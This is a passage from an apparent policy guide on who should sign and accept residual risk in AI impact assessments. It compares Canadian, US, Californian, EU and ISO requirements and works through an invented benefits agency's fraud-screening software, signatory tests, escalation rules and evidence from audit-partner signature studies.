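The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024) requires the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme to complete the assessment and release its results before the system goes into production. An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant, usually two levels below the minister. The deputy head, who runs the department, may name another senior official instead.

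The questionnaire also records the assistant deputy minister's name, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists among the project details. The public can see from this whose programme it is, but the name isn't a signature, because a junior analyst could fill it in.

Approval is a separate requirement that depends on the impact level. The law firm Osler's *Government of Canada’s Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists approval by the deputy head or the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, among the requirements that may apply. Under the original 2019 directive, Levels I and II needed no such approval, Level III needed the deputy head's, and Level IV needed the Treasury Board's. The Secretariat has revised the directive several times since, so a department should check the current Appendix C before relying on these approval rules.

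The approver authorizes the system to operate and does not merely confirm that the paperwork is complete. Matching the approver's seniority to the potential harm is sensible, but who must approve depends on the score. Under the 2019 ladder, the one extra safeguard point that moved the earlier example from Level III to Level II would also have removed the need for the deputy head's approval. If the Treasury Board approves a system, the decision is made by a committee, and no single minister has personally accepted the risk.

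Below Level III, those approval rules gave nobody outside the programme a decision to make. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tried to address a related gap in its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which recommends that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance and that the department send it to the Secretariat. Under the slightly different proposed wording, the official would approve a summary of how the use of the system is fair, effective and transparent and meets the directive's requirements, and the department would submit it before production.

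This would give the Secretariat something to check before launch, for both low-impact and high-impact systems. But an official would be vouching for the fairness of their own programme in a summary. An assistant deputy minister under pressure to launch would probably find it easy to approve the words "fair" and "effective" unless the Secretariat also asked for the error rates.

### Swearing that the information is true

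California's regulations, which the state's Office of Administrative Law approved on 23 September 2025 according to the legal news site Mondaq, use two separate records. The business keeps the first, which is the assessment itself. According to *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA*, by the law firm BCLP, the assessment must identify the individuals who reviewed or approved it. The business submits the second record, which contains a summary and an attestation, to the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy).

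According to FTI Consulting's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, the person who signs the attestation must be a member of the business's executive management team who is directly responsible for complying with the risk assessment rules. Baker McKenzie's *Now It’s Personal* adds that this person must know enough about the assessment to provide accurate information, have authority to submit it, and give their name, title, phone number and email address. A privacy officer who wrote the whole assessment but is not on the executive team could not sign.

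The executive makes the statement under penalty of perjury. Ankura's *Preparing for CCPA’s Proposed Article 10 Risk Assessments and Certification Mandates* quotes the May 2025 proposal, in which the signatory declares that "the risk assessment information submitted is true and correct". Baker McKenzie describes the attestation in the same terms. Perjury is a felony in California, punishable by two to four years in custody. The state's penal code also treats an unqualified statement of something a person doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood, so an executive who signs without reading the submission risks committing perjury.

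This is the harshest personal consequence in any of these rules, but it applies to a fairly narrow statement. Suppose a retail chain uses software to reject job applicants, and its assessment records that the software turns away far more qualified older applicants than younger ones. If the summary is accurate, the executive can truthfully sign it, because the attestation covers only whether the information is true, not whether the chain should use the software.

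The oath may also make the submission less informative. *California's Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a business must describe its processing activities and the categories of personal information involved, and warns that poor descriptions could invite regulatory scrutiny. Lawyers who read that advice will check every sentence, which should make the submission more accurate, but they will probably also cut anything the regulations don't require.

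The timing limits the attestation's value as a safeguard. Submissions for assessments from 2026 and 2027 are due by 1 April 2028, and later ones are due by 1 April of the year after the assessment. If the retail chain finished its assessment in January 2026 and launched the software the next month, an executive could be attesting to it more than two years after the software began rejecting people, and may not have worked there when the chain made the decision. The approvers named inside the assessment are more likely to have had a chance to stop the launch, but they don't swear to anything.

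### A duty on the organisation

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, as an organisation, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but doesn't specify who inside the organisation writes, reviews or approves it. Under Article 27(3), the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority by submitting the filled-out template. The authority doesn't have to approve anything, and Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to wait for a reply.

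Under Article 46(1), an authority can let a system onto the market before its conformity assessment if there are exceptional reasons, such as public security. In those cases, deployers may be exempt from notifying, but they still have to do the FRIA.

The draft template seems unlikely to require an approver, because it is based on Article 27(1), which has no item for one, and the European Commission's announcement doesn't mention one. Even if the final form has a box for a name, it would only identify the person who completed or sent the form, because the law has no step at which anyone accepts the risk.

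The omission is odd because the Act is more specific about people elsewhere. Article 26 requires a deployer to assign human oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The benefits agency would therefore have to formally assign oversight to the investigators who check flags, but would not need a formal assignment for the director who decided to hold payments.

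Before putting the fraud software on the market, the vendor, as its provider, must draw up an EU declaration of conformity stating that the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex V requires the declaration to include a signature, the name and function of the person who signed, and on whose behalf they signed. The vendor issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, so the vendor, not the person who signed, is responsible for the system.

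So a claimant's lawyer could find out who at the vendor vouched for the software, but the FRIA might not show who at the agency decided to use it on 100,000 claims a year. National administrative law or the agency's own rules may still require a signature. If they don't, the agency should add an approval page to its copy of the FRIA.

The EU has a more detailed scheme for providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment under which these providers divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must describe the division in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

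The code doesn't apply to a benefits agency, but its categories are useful there. The head of claims might own the risk, a risk office might support and monitor that person's work, internal auditors might provide assurance, and the agency's board might oversee them all. The head of claims would then sign as owner. The auditors wouldn't sign, because they couldn't credibly check a risk they had accepted themselves. The commitment on resources is also worth copying, since an owner with no budget can't hire the investigators needed to keep delays under five days.

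#### The data protection officer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar structure to Article 27 but adds an adviser. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must carry out the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). If it has a data protection officer, it must ask for that officer's advice. The officer also monitors how the organisation carries out the DPIA, but the controller makes the decision. The GDPR doesn't specify who must sign the DPIA.

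The officer's independence is a good reason not to ask them to sign for the risk. The controller may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, dismiss them for doing it, or give them other duties that create a conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding the objectives and methods of processing. An officer who accepted the residual risk of the fraud software would come close to making such a decision, and would then have to monitor it.

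A signature that records advice is fine. The UK data protection regulator's sample DPIA form has separate lines for who approved the measures, who approved the residual risks, what the data protection officer advised, and who accepted or overruled that advice. If the head of claims overrules the officer, the form has space for the reasons. This sign-off page is better than anything in the AI Act, and an agency could adapt it for a FRIA in a few minutes.

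If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite safeguards, the controller must also consult the data protection regulator before it starts processing. Article 27 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent step. A European agency that combines a DPIA and an FRIA, as Article 27(4) now allows, should not treat the data protection officer's advice as approval of the FRIA, because the officer may have looked at little beyond the handling of personal data.

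### The provisions compared

The table lists only what each text itself requires or recommends. "Not specified" means that the organisation has to decide.

| Instrument | Drafter | Reviewer | Signatory or approver | What they sign or approve | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not specified | Not specified | "Designated management" for the risk; not specified for the assessment | Risk treatment plan and residual risks; separately, the adequacy of documents | Interested parties that the organisation selects |
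| ISO/IEC 42005 (guidance) | Not specified | Not specified | Whoever the organisation's approval process names | Depends on that process | Management reviews and other internal processes |
| M-25-21, impact assessment | The agency | Someone in the agency who took no part in development | The individual accepting the risk | Acceptance of the risk | The agency's file; OMB can ask for a report on compliance |
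| M-25-21, waiver | Chief AI officer | Other relevant officials, in coordination | Chief AI officer, who can't delegate | A written determination, certified again each year | OMB within 30 days; the public gets a summary |
| Canada's directive | Assistant deputy minister or another named senior official is responsible | Peer reviewers, depending on level | Deputy head or Treasury Board, depending on level | Permission for the system to operate | The public, through government websites |
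| California's regulations | The business | People whom the assessment must name | An executive directly responsible for compliance | A declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the submitted information is true | California Privacy Protection Agency |
| EU AI Act, FRIA | The deployer | Not specified | Not specified | No signature required | Market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, declaration of conformity | The provider | An outside body for some biometric systems | A person whose name and function appear on it | A statement that the system meets the Act's requirements | National authorities, on request |
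| GDPR, DPIA | The controller | Data protection officer, who advises | Not specified | No signature required | The data protection regulator, if a high risk remains |

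## Choosing the right person to sign

Most of these rules let the organisation choose who signs, and many organisations never do. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models, reports that deployments routinely lack a named accountable person or body. It adds that authors who call for human oversight often don't specify who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. An organisation should decide what a signature means before it chooses who signs.

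### Four acts behind one signature

In the invented benefits agency, each of the four possible meanings of a signature could have its own line and wording:

| Act | Wording for the fraud software | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Vouching for the facts | "The figures in version 3 are accurate, and I have left out nothing important that I know of." | Project lead |
| Confirming the review | "I took no part in development. I checked the error rates and the delays, and I attach three objections." | Independent reviewer |
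| Accepting the residual risk | "I have read the objections, and I accept the delays and the possible loss of homes described here." | The person who passes the tests below |
| Authorising deployment | "The other three people have signed, and staff have tested the five-day release. The software may start on 1 June." | Whoever controls the release |

If everyone signs on the same line, each person can later claim that their signature meant the least demanding thing it could have meant. The project lead might say she vouched only for the numbers, the reviewer that he confirmed only that a review took place, and the head of claims that she took the reviewer's signature to mean the system was safe. All three could be telling the truth, in which case nobody accepted the risk.

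Accepting the risk and authorising deployment are the two decisions easiest to confuse. Suppose the head of claims accepts the risk in March because a team will make emergency payments within 24 hours, but the agency can't staff that team until May. If accepting the risk also authorises deployment, the software could run for two months without a safeguard that the acceptance relied on. One person may make both decisions, but should sign for each separately, on different dates if necessary.

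An official accepts the risk on behalf of the people who would go without money, and those people haven't accepted it themselves. The organisation should therefore be particularly careful about who that official is.

### Five tests for the person who accepts the risk

1. Could this person switch the system off tomorrow without asking permission?
2. If the system harms people, will somebody demand an explanation from this person, and can they do anything about a bad answer?
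3. Does this person know enough to find a weak point in the assessment?
4. Did the reviewer send the objections to this person directly and in full?
5. Could this person refuse without losing a bonus, missing a target or annoying the boss?

The second test comes from a standard account of accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a relationship with a *forum*, a person or body that can ask for information, discuss the answer and impose a sanction. In Kun's view, there is no accountability without the sanction. A board could be the forum for a chief executive, and a chief executive for the head of claims. A signatory whom nobody will ever question fails this test, however senior.

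An organisation can pass the first test and fail the second. One criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is whether an AI company has a clearly defined owner for every key risk. The chipmaker Nvidia scores 50% on it. Its framework describes clear roles, and teams with authority to intervene in product launches, but doesn't identify any risk owners.

A candidate can pass the knowledge test without a degree in statistics. For the fraud software, the test could be to explain why three out of four flagged claimants are honest even though the software passes 95% of honest claims. A candidate who can't explain this after a half-hour briefing is not ready to accept the risk.

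Hardly anyone in an organisation passes the fifth test completely, but a manager whose bonus depends on launching by June falls much further short than one who would be mildly embarrassed by a delay. If the head of claims has a target for fraud savings, the agency can add a target for keeping down the number of honest claimants wrongly delayed, so that the head also has a reason to avoid a bad launch.

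### The candidates

| Candidate | Can stop the system | Answers for the outcome | Can question the document | Sees the objections | Free of pressure to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | Sometimes | For delivery only | Yes | Yes, and could bury them | No |
| Business owner, such as the head of claims | Yes | Yes | With a briefing | If the reviewer sends them directly | No |
| Chief AI officer | Only with a veto | Rarely | On the technology | Yes | Partly |
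| Legal or data protection officer | Rarely | No | On the law | Yes | Mostly |
| Ethics committee | Rarely | Not as individuals | Depends on the members | Yes | Mostly |
| Chief executive or board | Yes | For everything | Rarely without help | Often only in summary | Not after announcing the savings |

The project lead knows the system best, including which figures came from careful tests and which were hurried guesses. That is a good reason to have the lead vouch for the facts. But a lead who also accepted the risk would be judging their own work. The lead may also have moved to another project a year after launch, while claimants are still waiting for money.

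A business owner is the manager responsible for the service that uses the system. In the benefits agency, that is the head of claims, who hears the complaints and runs the process that causes the delays. This manager can reduce the harm as well as accept it, for example by moving investigators to the queue. The objection to having the head of claims sign is that they probably asked for the software and may already have put the savings in next year's budget.

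A chief AI officer sees many systems and can hold them all to the same standard. The officer will notice if the fraud team calls a 9% error rate "low" when the housing team had to fix a rate of 6%. But the officer can't hire investigators or change the payment process, and won't have to explain a missed rent payment to a claimant. The officer also isn't necessarily neutral. In M-25-21, Vought gives the chief AI officer the job of helping to "champion their agency's AI goals", so a federal officer may be detached from the benefits programme but still want to use more AI.

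Lawyers and data protection officers should advise on the risk but not accept it. They are used to telling managers things they don't want to hear, but the questions they are trained to answer are narrower than the one the signatory has to decide. For example, a five-day delay might be lawful and still be a bad idea.

An ethics committee can include people the agency would never employ as managers, such as a welfare adviser or a former claimant. It can also keep questioning a project team over time. Kun quotes a study of a video surveillance project in which accountability was "distributed among project members and the ethics board", and the team took questions away between meetings and came back with answers. This makes the committee a good place for discussion, but it isn't a good signatory because its members don't run the system, may meet once a month, and can each say afterwards that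 they had doubts but went along with the majority.

The chief executive has authority over both the head of claims and the chief AI officer, and can pay for safeguards that neither of them could afford. A board can also question the chief executive. But a chief executive who gets eighty assessments a year won't have time to study them, and will read only the summaries and sign every assessment. That is worse than having a head of service read each one properly.

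"Top management" can also be less senior than the term suggests. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as whoever directs and controls the organisation at the highest level. If the management system covers only part of the organisation, however, top management is whoever runs that part. If the agency sought certification for its fraud unit alone, the head of that unit would be top management, so the people who wanted the software would be the ones approving it.

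### Business owner or central officer

The serious candidates are the business owner and a central officer, such as the chief AI officer. One argument for the central officer is that people are bad at judging projects they want. The head of claims, for example, may sincerely believe that the delays will be short and find the reviewer's objections fussy. A central officer with no stake in the programme would read the same document more objectively and, after fifty assessments, would recognise a safeguard that never works.

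A business owner who doesn't have to accept the risk can treat it as somebody else's problem. Once the chief AI officer has signed, the head of claims can say that the experts approved the software, and has less reason to watch what it does, while the officer can say that claims staff ran it badly. Only the head of claims controls the queue, the letters and the emergency payments, which affect the harm at least as much as the model does.

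The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gets around this by giving its four risk responsibilities to different people:

- The executives who run research or product development own the risks that come from their work.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the management of those risks, and must not also run the activities that produce them.
- A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the whole process.
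- Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, give that body assurance that the process is adequate.

Small companies may use a simpler version. The European Commission's October 2026 report on the code concentrates on this separation because it most needs clarification, and relates it to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The report also turns the legal text into a checklist for providers. The code deals with society-wide risks, and its companies are far larger than most benefits agencies, but the separation doesn't depend on the scale of the risk or the size of the organisation.

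For an impact assessment, the business owner should probably accept the risk, and the central officer should be able to hold the launch and refer the decision to someone more senior, but not approve it. A mistaken hold delays the agency by a few weeks. If the central officer could also approve the launch, claimants might lose their homes because of a mistaken approval, and the business owner, who controls the payments, could use that approval as an excuse.

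A central officer who has to work with the head of claims for years may be reluctant to use the hold, especially if both report to an executive who wants the launch. The officer should therefore be able to go straight to the board. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture are also relevant, including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff who feel comfortable raising concerns and don't suffer for it.

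Sometimes the central officer is the business owner. If twelve departments use one AI assistant that the chief AI officer's team runs, no head of department can switch it off for everyone. The officer should then accept the risks of the shared platform, and each head of department should accept the risks of using it in that department's work. Somebody else would have to do the monitoring.

### An escalation rule

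A business owner shouldn't be able to accept every risk. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) reports that decentralised organisations often have no single escalation path for high-risk projects, and that business units may handle incidents without telling anyone else. Without a rule for escalation, the seniority of the person who decides will depend on who happens to be worried.

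The rule below is one workable version. No standard or law prescribes these levels or periods.

| Worst residual harm that could credibly happen to anyone | Who accepts the risk | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and fully reversible, such as a bank charge that the agency refunds | Manager of the service | 24 months |
| Serious but reversible, such as several days without income | Head of the programme, with the chief AI officer's written opinion | 12 months |
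| Very severe or hard to reverse, such as losing a home | Chief executive, on the recommendation of the head of the programme; the board receives a copy | 6 months |
| Very severe or hard to reverse, with no tested safeguard or no limit at which the system would stop | Nobody, so the system doesn't launch | None |

If the signatory wants to overrule an objection from the reviewer or the chief AI officer, the decision moves up one level, as far as the chief executive. The last row follows the principle in M-25-21 that an agency must stop using an AI system if proper mitigation isn't possible.

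The rule considers severity and ignores likelihood, so a team can't lower the level by calculating the likelihood over a larger group. But the rule then depends heavily on how "credibly" is interpreted, since almost any mistake about money could in theory lead to someone losing their home. A reasonable standard is a plausible chain of events plus some evidence that it happens, such as a known case or a group already close to serious harm. The independent reviewer should apply this standard, because the project team has an interest in the answer.

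If the only risk from the fraud software were a wait of up to five days, the decision would go to the head of claims. But two people the agency interviewed had lost their home after a delay, and the agency can't estimate how far the new safeguards will reduce that risk. The decision goes to the chief executive because there is a credible chain of events leading to that harm and some evidence for it. The entry has stop conditions, so the last row doesn't apply as long as staff have tested both the emergency payments and the five-day release.

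The chief executive should then ask questions that the head of claims may have been too close to the work to ask. Why can't the agency keep paying people while investigators check their claims? How would it find out that someone had lost their home because of a flag? The entry commits the agency to stopping the software if that happens, but evicted claimants don't usually tell the agency. The chief executive could require staff to phone 100 cleared claimants a month and ask how the delay had affected them.

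If the agency kept paying people during the check, nobody would miss a rent payment because of a flag. The worst remaining harm might be a distressing letter and a few hours spent finding documents, and the head of claims could accept that. So the rule rewards a team for removing a harm, because a decision at a lower level is usually quicker. It also gives teams a reason to claim safeguards they haven't built, so the reviewer should count only safeguards that staff have tested when setting the level.

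The agency should adjust the rule if the chief executive gets more than about one assessment a month. Finding out why so many systems reach the chief executive is better than raising the threshold. If eight of twelve assessments involve stopped payments, the agency needs a general policy on stopping payments.

### When and how a signature counts

#### Refusal and conditions

A signatory who has never refused anything may have been lucky with projects or may not feel free to refuse. The rules should treat refusal as a normal outcome. The signatory writes down the reason, the refusal stays in the file, and the team can change the system and come back to the same person. The team can also appeal to the next level with the refusal attached, but it can't seek approval from a more lenient manager at the same level. Silence should count as refusal, because if assessments were approved whenever nobody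 objected within ten days, a system could launch without review while the signatory was on holiday.

Conditional approval is often better than outright approval or rejection. For example, the agency could approve the fraud software for group A only, and verify from the payment records that this limit is being followed. "Approved subject to continued attention to fairness" is effectively unconditional, because it sets no requirement that the agency can check.

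Where possible, the team should have to meet conditions before launch, because switching a system off later is much harder. If a condition can only apply after launch, the approval should lapse on a fixed date unless somebody shows that the team has met it.

#### Expiry and delegation

An acceptance should cover one version of the assessment, one use and a fixed period. It should end on its expiry date, when the system changes significantly, or when the signatory leaves the post. The successor, such as a new head of claims, should have perhaps 30 days to read the assessment and sign or refuse.

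An expiry date on a sign-off only matters if something happens when it passes. The agency can stop using the fraud software and return to random checks. A hospital that depends on a system to spot sepsis may not be able to switch it off safely on that date, so the chief executive should decide in advance whether it may keep running for a short time and who will chase the overdue review.

A delegate has to pass the same five tests as the person who delegates. The most common failure is probably a holiday deputy who has authority to sign but not to stop anything. A delegation should be in writing, with a date and a maximum severity. M-25-21 requires that agency heads be able to delegate both "responsibilities and accountability" for accepting risk, so that officials can act quickly. The more cautious view is that a manager who delegates a task still has to answer for the choice of delegate.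 For example, an agency head who let a junior official accept the risk of evictions should expect questions about that decision.

#### Joint signatures

Sometimes no one person controls the harm. If the head of claims runs the investigations and the head of payments runs the release on day five, each should sign and state which part they are accepting. Further signatures tend to weaken the sign-off, because people who sign the same statement can each assume that the others have read the document.

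But relying on one name can also weaken oversight by others. Since January 2017, American accounting firms have had to disclose the *engagement partner* for each company audit, meaning the senior accountant who leads it. *What's in a Name?* (Basu and Shekhar, 2022) presents a theoretical model of the effect. A named partner has more reason to do good work because their reputation is at stake, but the other partners have less reason to monitor them, so quality may fall overall. Similarly, the benefits agency's chief AI officer might check the fraud software less carefully once only the head of claims will take the blame. Having the officer sign a separate statement about the quality of the monitoring should help.

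#### Provider and deployer

The vendor and the agency should sign for different things. The vendor, as provider, can vouch for the software version, its test results and its known limits. The agency shouldn't vouch for training data it has never seen. As deployer, though, it decides whether a high score stops a payment, so only the agency can accept the risk to claimants, and a vendor's signature under "residual risk accepted" would be meaningless.

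There may also be a company between the model's provider and the agency. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish providers from *integrators*, who add the instructions, tools and data sources that turn a language model into a working application. If a consultancy connected a model to the agency's claim files, it should vouch for that connection separately. Each supplier's signature should apply only to a numbered version, so that an unsigned update is easy to notice.

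### Whether signing changes conduct

All this assumes that signing makes a difference. The best evidence comes from auditing, because researchers can compare audits from before and after several countries began requiring audit partners to sign or be named.

The UK has required the engagement partner to sign the audit report since April 2009. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under the rule with the year before. According to Accounting Today's *Studies Back Need for Lead Auditor Identification*, they used between 726 and 1,168 companies on the London Stock Exchange, depending on the measure. The changes were large:

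| Measure | Change in the first year |
|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals (unusual accounting adjustments that can be a sign of manipulated profits) | Down 26% |
| Companies reporting tiny earnings gains, another warning sign | From 19% to 9.2% |
| Audit opinions with a qualification | From 3.3% to 6.5% |
| Audit fees, after adjusting for other factors | 13.2% higher than expected |

The period was 2008 to 2010, during a financial crisis, when many other things might have changed how companies and auditors behaved. Carcello and Li compared their results with those of companies in the United States and continental Europe and still attributed the improvement to the signature.

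Later work has made this result look much less secure. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compares UK companies with those in four European markets that had adopted partner signatures earlier. It finds that earnings manipulation increased after the UK rule, and calls the signature largely ceremonial. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compares Dutch audits before and after a similar rule, and also with UK audits. It detected no substantial change in quality.

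The American rule gave researchers a chance to use better comparisons. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher audit quality and higher fees in the first year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, also saw changes when they simply compared the first year with the year before, though not all were improvements. They then asked whether the same changes had happened where the rule made no difference. (Li is the same Li who co-wrote the British study.)

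For this they needed companies that the rule shouldn't affect. Companies in one control group had already named their audit partner in published material from shareholders' meetings. Those in another had received their audit reports shortly before the rule took effect, so they faced similar economic conditions without the new disclosure. The main samples had between 2,203 and 3,226 companies. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of the rule on eight of nine measures of quality. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings somewhat sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first control group, but not detectably relative to the second.

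The American estimates for abnormal accruals were precise enough to rule out an improvement as large as the one Carcello and Li reported in Britain, though not a smaller one. The estimated effect of the American rule lay between −0.019 and +0.014, while the corresponding British estimate was −0.041. The American study covers only the first year, and effects on a partner's reputation could take longer to appear.

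The British and American studies also tested different requirements. British partners sign the audit report in their own name. American partners sign in the name of the firm, which names the partner in a separate form up to 35 days after the report first appears in a filing with the securities regulator. The American audit regulator first proposed a personal signature, partly because it thought the act of signing had a psychological effect, but settled for the form after years of opposition from accounting firms. So the American study is evidence about naming people, and doesn't settle whether signing affects them.

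#### The "signing first" study

A famous claim about that psychological effect has been discredited. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Their evidence included laboratory experiments and mileage reports for more than 13,000 car insurance policies.

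In 2020 the same five researchers, with two others, reported that they did not find the effect in five further experiments or in a repeat of one of the originals with over 1,200 people. The next year, the research blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data could not be genuine. For example, customers' reported driving was spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, whereas in real data most people drive moderate distances and very few drive extreme ones. The journal retracted the paper that September.

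The study was about where to sign, so its retraction removes the main reason for putting the signature box on the first page but doesn't show that signatures are useless. In an impact assessment, the box should come after the reviewer's objections, so that the signatory has to go past them to sign.

#### How far the evidence applies to AI

Audit partners resemble the project lead more than the head of claims, because they give a professional opinion on whether somebody else's figures are right rather than decide that some members of the public should bear a risk. The audit studies are therefore mostly evidence about vouching for facts, with very little bearing on accepting residual risk.

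The conditions around the signature also differ, in ways that could make it matter more or less than it does in auditing. Accounting firms argued that American audit partners were already accountable because they faced inspections, penalties and lawsuits, and that publishing their names would add little. An official who launches an AI system may face none of these, so a signature could make more of a difference. But investors read audit reports, and a partner's clients can look up the partner's name. If the impact assessment stays in an agency's files, the signatory has much less reputation at stake.

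The rise in fees may be the most useful warning. Partners may have done more work, or firms may only have charged for the extra personal risk. Cunningham and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which named partners collect more evidence and report more cautiously than is ideal. AI signatories might likewise order unnecessary tests or refuse a harmless system, because they could be blamed only for a bad launch. An agency can limit this by making clear that it won't punish an official who read the objections and made a reasonable decision just because the decision turned out badly.

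On this evidence, a signature probably has a small effect on conduct at best, and it shouldn't count as a safeguard when anyone rates the residual risk. The better reasons to require one are that the organisation has to get the objections to somebody who can stop the system, and that everyone knows whom to ask afterwards. Both depend much more on choosing the right person than on the act of signing.

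A large organisation could test the psychological part fairly cheaply. For a year, it could ask a randomly chosen half of its signatories to write two sentences in their own words on the worst harm they are accepting and why, while the other half just sign. It could then compare how often each group refuses or sets conditions. Because refusals only measure caution, it could also compare how many people are harmed by the systems each group approves.

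## Why the record is treated as an auditable control

An auditor who visits the invented benefits agency in October can't observe what its chief executive was thinking in May. The chief executive may remember reading the reviewer's objections, but people tend to remember their own decisions favorably, especially those that went wrong. A dated assessment that the chief executive approved before the launch and nobody has changed since is much better evidence that the agency considered the harm in time.

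ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines audit evidence as relevant records, statements of fact or other information that an auditor can verify. A chief executive's statement therefore counts as evidence only if the auditor can check it.

A record is stronger evidence that an assessment was written than that anyone thought it through. A consultant or a language model can produce forty fluent pages in an afternoon, and a signature under them shows little. A careful auditor therefore also looks for effects outside the file. In the worked example, eight claimants at a workshop on 12 February objected to the phrase "suspected irregularity". If the edit history of the agency's letter template shows that staff deleted the phrase on 16 February, the workshop probably led to the deletion. The project team would find it hard to fake that history in October if another team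 runs the letter system.

The record can also be a control in its own right. ISO/IEC 42001 lists the documentation of impact assessments among its controls, but a record that nothing else depends on protects nobody and is at best evidence. Suppose nobody at the agency can switch on a version of the fraud software without entering an approval number for that version. A missing approval then blocks the launch, and an approval that covers only group A keeps the software away from group B.

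### The chain in ISO/IEC 42001

An auditor can trace an impact assessment through the standard, from the written procedure to the correction of mistakes. The middle column below paraphrases the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards. A *nonconformity* is a failure to meet a requirement.

| Provision | What the organisation has to do | What the benefits agency could show |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 6.1.4 | Define a process for assessing consequences for people and society, and document the result | Its written procedure |
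| Clause 8.4 | Carry out assessments at planned intervals or when someone proposes a significant change, and keep the results | Versions 1 to 3 of the fraud assessment |
| Control A.5.2 | Have an assessment process that covers the system's whole life cycle | Rules for pilots, updates and retirement |
| Control A.5.3 | Document the results and keep them for a defined period | Its retention schedule |
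| Control A.5.4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups | The entries on delayed payments and lost homes |
| Control A.5.5 | Assess effects on society | The entry on people who are afraid to claim |
| Clause 7.5 | Control documents, including their approval, versions, storage and disposal | The version history and access rights |
| Clause 9.2 | Audit the management system internally | The last internal audit report |
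| Clause 9.3 | Have top management review the system | Minutes and decisions |
| Clause 10.2 | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | A log of corrections, with proof that they worked |

An organisation can leave out the four A.5 controls if it justifies this in its *statement of applicability*, which lists its controls and the reasons for including or excluding them. It can't leave out clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 this way, because they are requirements of the standard. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board that reproduces most of the rules for certifiers, requires the certifier to confirm that the client addresses all requirements.

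An organisation therefore gains little by excluding the controls. If the agency dropped A.5.5 on the grounds that its software has no effect on society, clause 6.1.4 would still require it to determine the consequences for society. Dropping A.5.3 would matter more, because the agency would no longer have to keep its results for a defined period, though clause 8.4 would still require it to keep them.

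An organisation can avoid scrutiny more effectively by narrowing the scope of its management system, because it decides which activities the system covers and the clauses apply only to those. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. That should stop the agency from including the fraud model while excluding the payments that model delays, but it probably wouldn't stop the agency from seeking a certificate for its chatbot team alone.

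#### Versions and retention

Suppose a newspaper reports in September that a wrongly flagged claimant has lost her home, and a manager then adds a paragraph about emergency payments to the assessment. If the new file overwrites the old one, it will look to an auditor as if the agency had already planned for the problem. Keeping both versions lets the auditor see that the plan came after the eviction.

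Clause 7.5.3 requires the organisation to protect its documents from improper use and loss of integrity, and to control changes where applicable. The easiest way to do this is to lock each approved version, store it where the project team can't edit it, and have the storage system record the date. The reviewer's objections should stay with the version they concern, even if the team later resolves them.

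The standard doesn't set a retention period. Its guidance lets an organisation follow its own schedule or take account of legal requirements, which vary. California's regulations require a business to keep its risk assessments for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completion, whichever is later. The EU AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but Article 27 sets no period for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

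Keeping logs for six months is too short for a yearly audit. An auditor who arrives after eleven months could find a perfect assessment but no logs to show which version of the software ran in the spring. An agency should keep the assessment, its earlier versions and the supporting evidence while the system is in use, and afterwards until claimants can no longer bring a case. For most purposes it can keep the monthly counts, the query that produced them and the software version instead of storing everyone's claim file for a decade, and delete the personal details when data protection law requires it.

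#### Internal audit and correction

Under clause 9.2, internal auditors check whether the organisation follows the standard and its own rules, and whether the system works in practice. The organisation must choose auditors who can be objective. In the benefits agency, someone from the pensions department could audit the fraud file, but the fraud project's manager could not.

Top management then considers trends in audit results and nonconformities under clause 9.3. A trend can hide a serious case. A drop from five nonconformities to three looks like progress even if one of the three involved families without money, so the report to management should describe any nonconformity that affected the public.

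Under Clause 10.2, the organisation then corrects the problem and deals with its consequences, looks for the cause, checks whether the same thing has happened elsewhere, and reviews whether the correction worked. If payments were late because an automatic release didn't run on public holidays, the organisation would correct the problem by changing the timetable, and deal with the consequences by finding the claimants who waited and refunding their late fees.

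### An audit of the fraud-screening file

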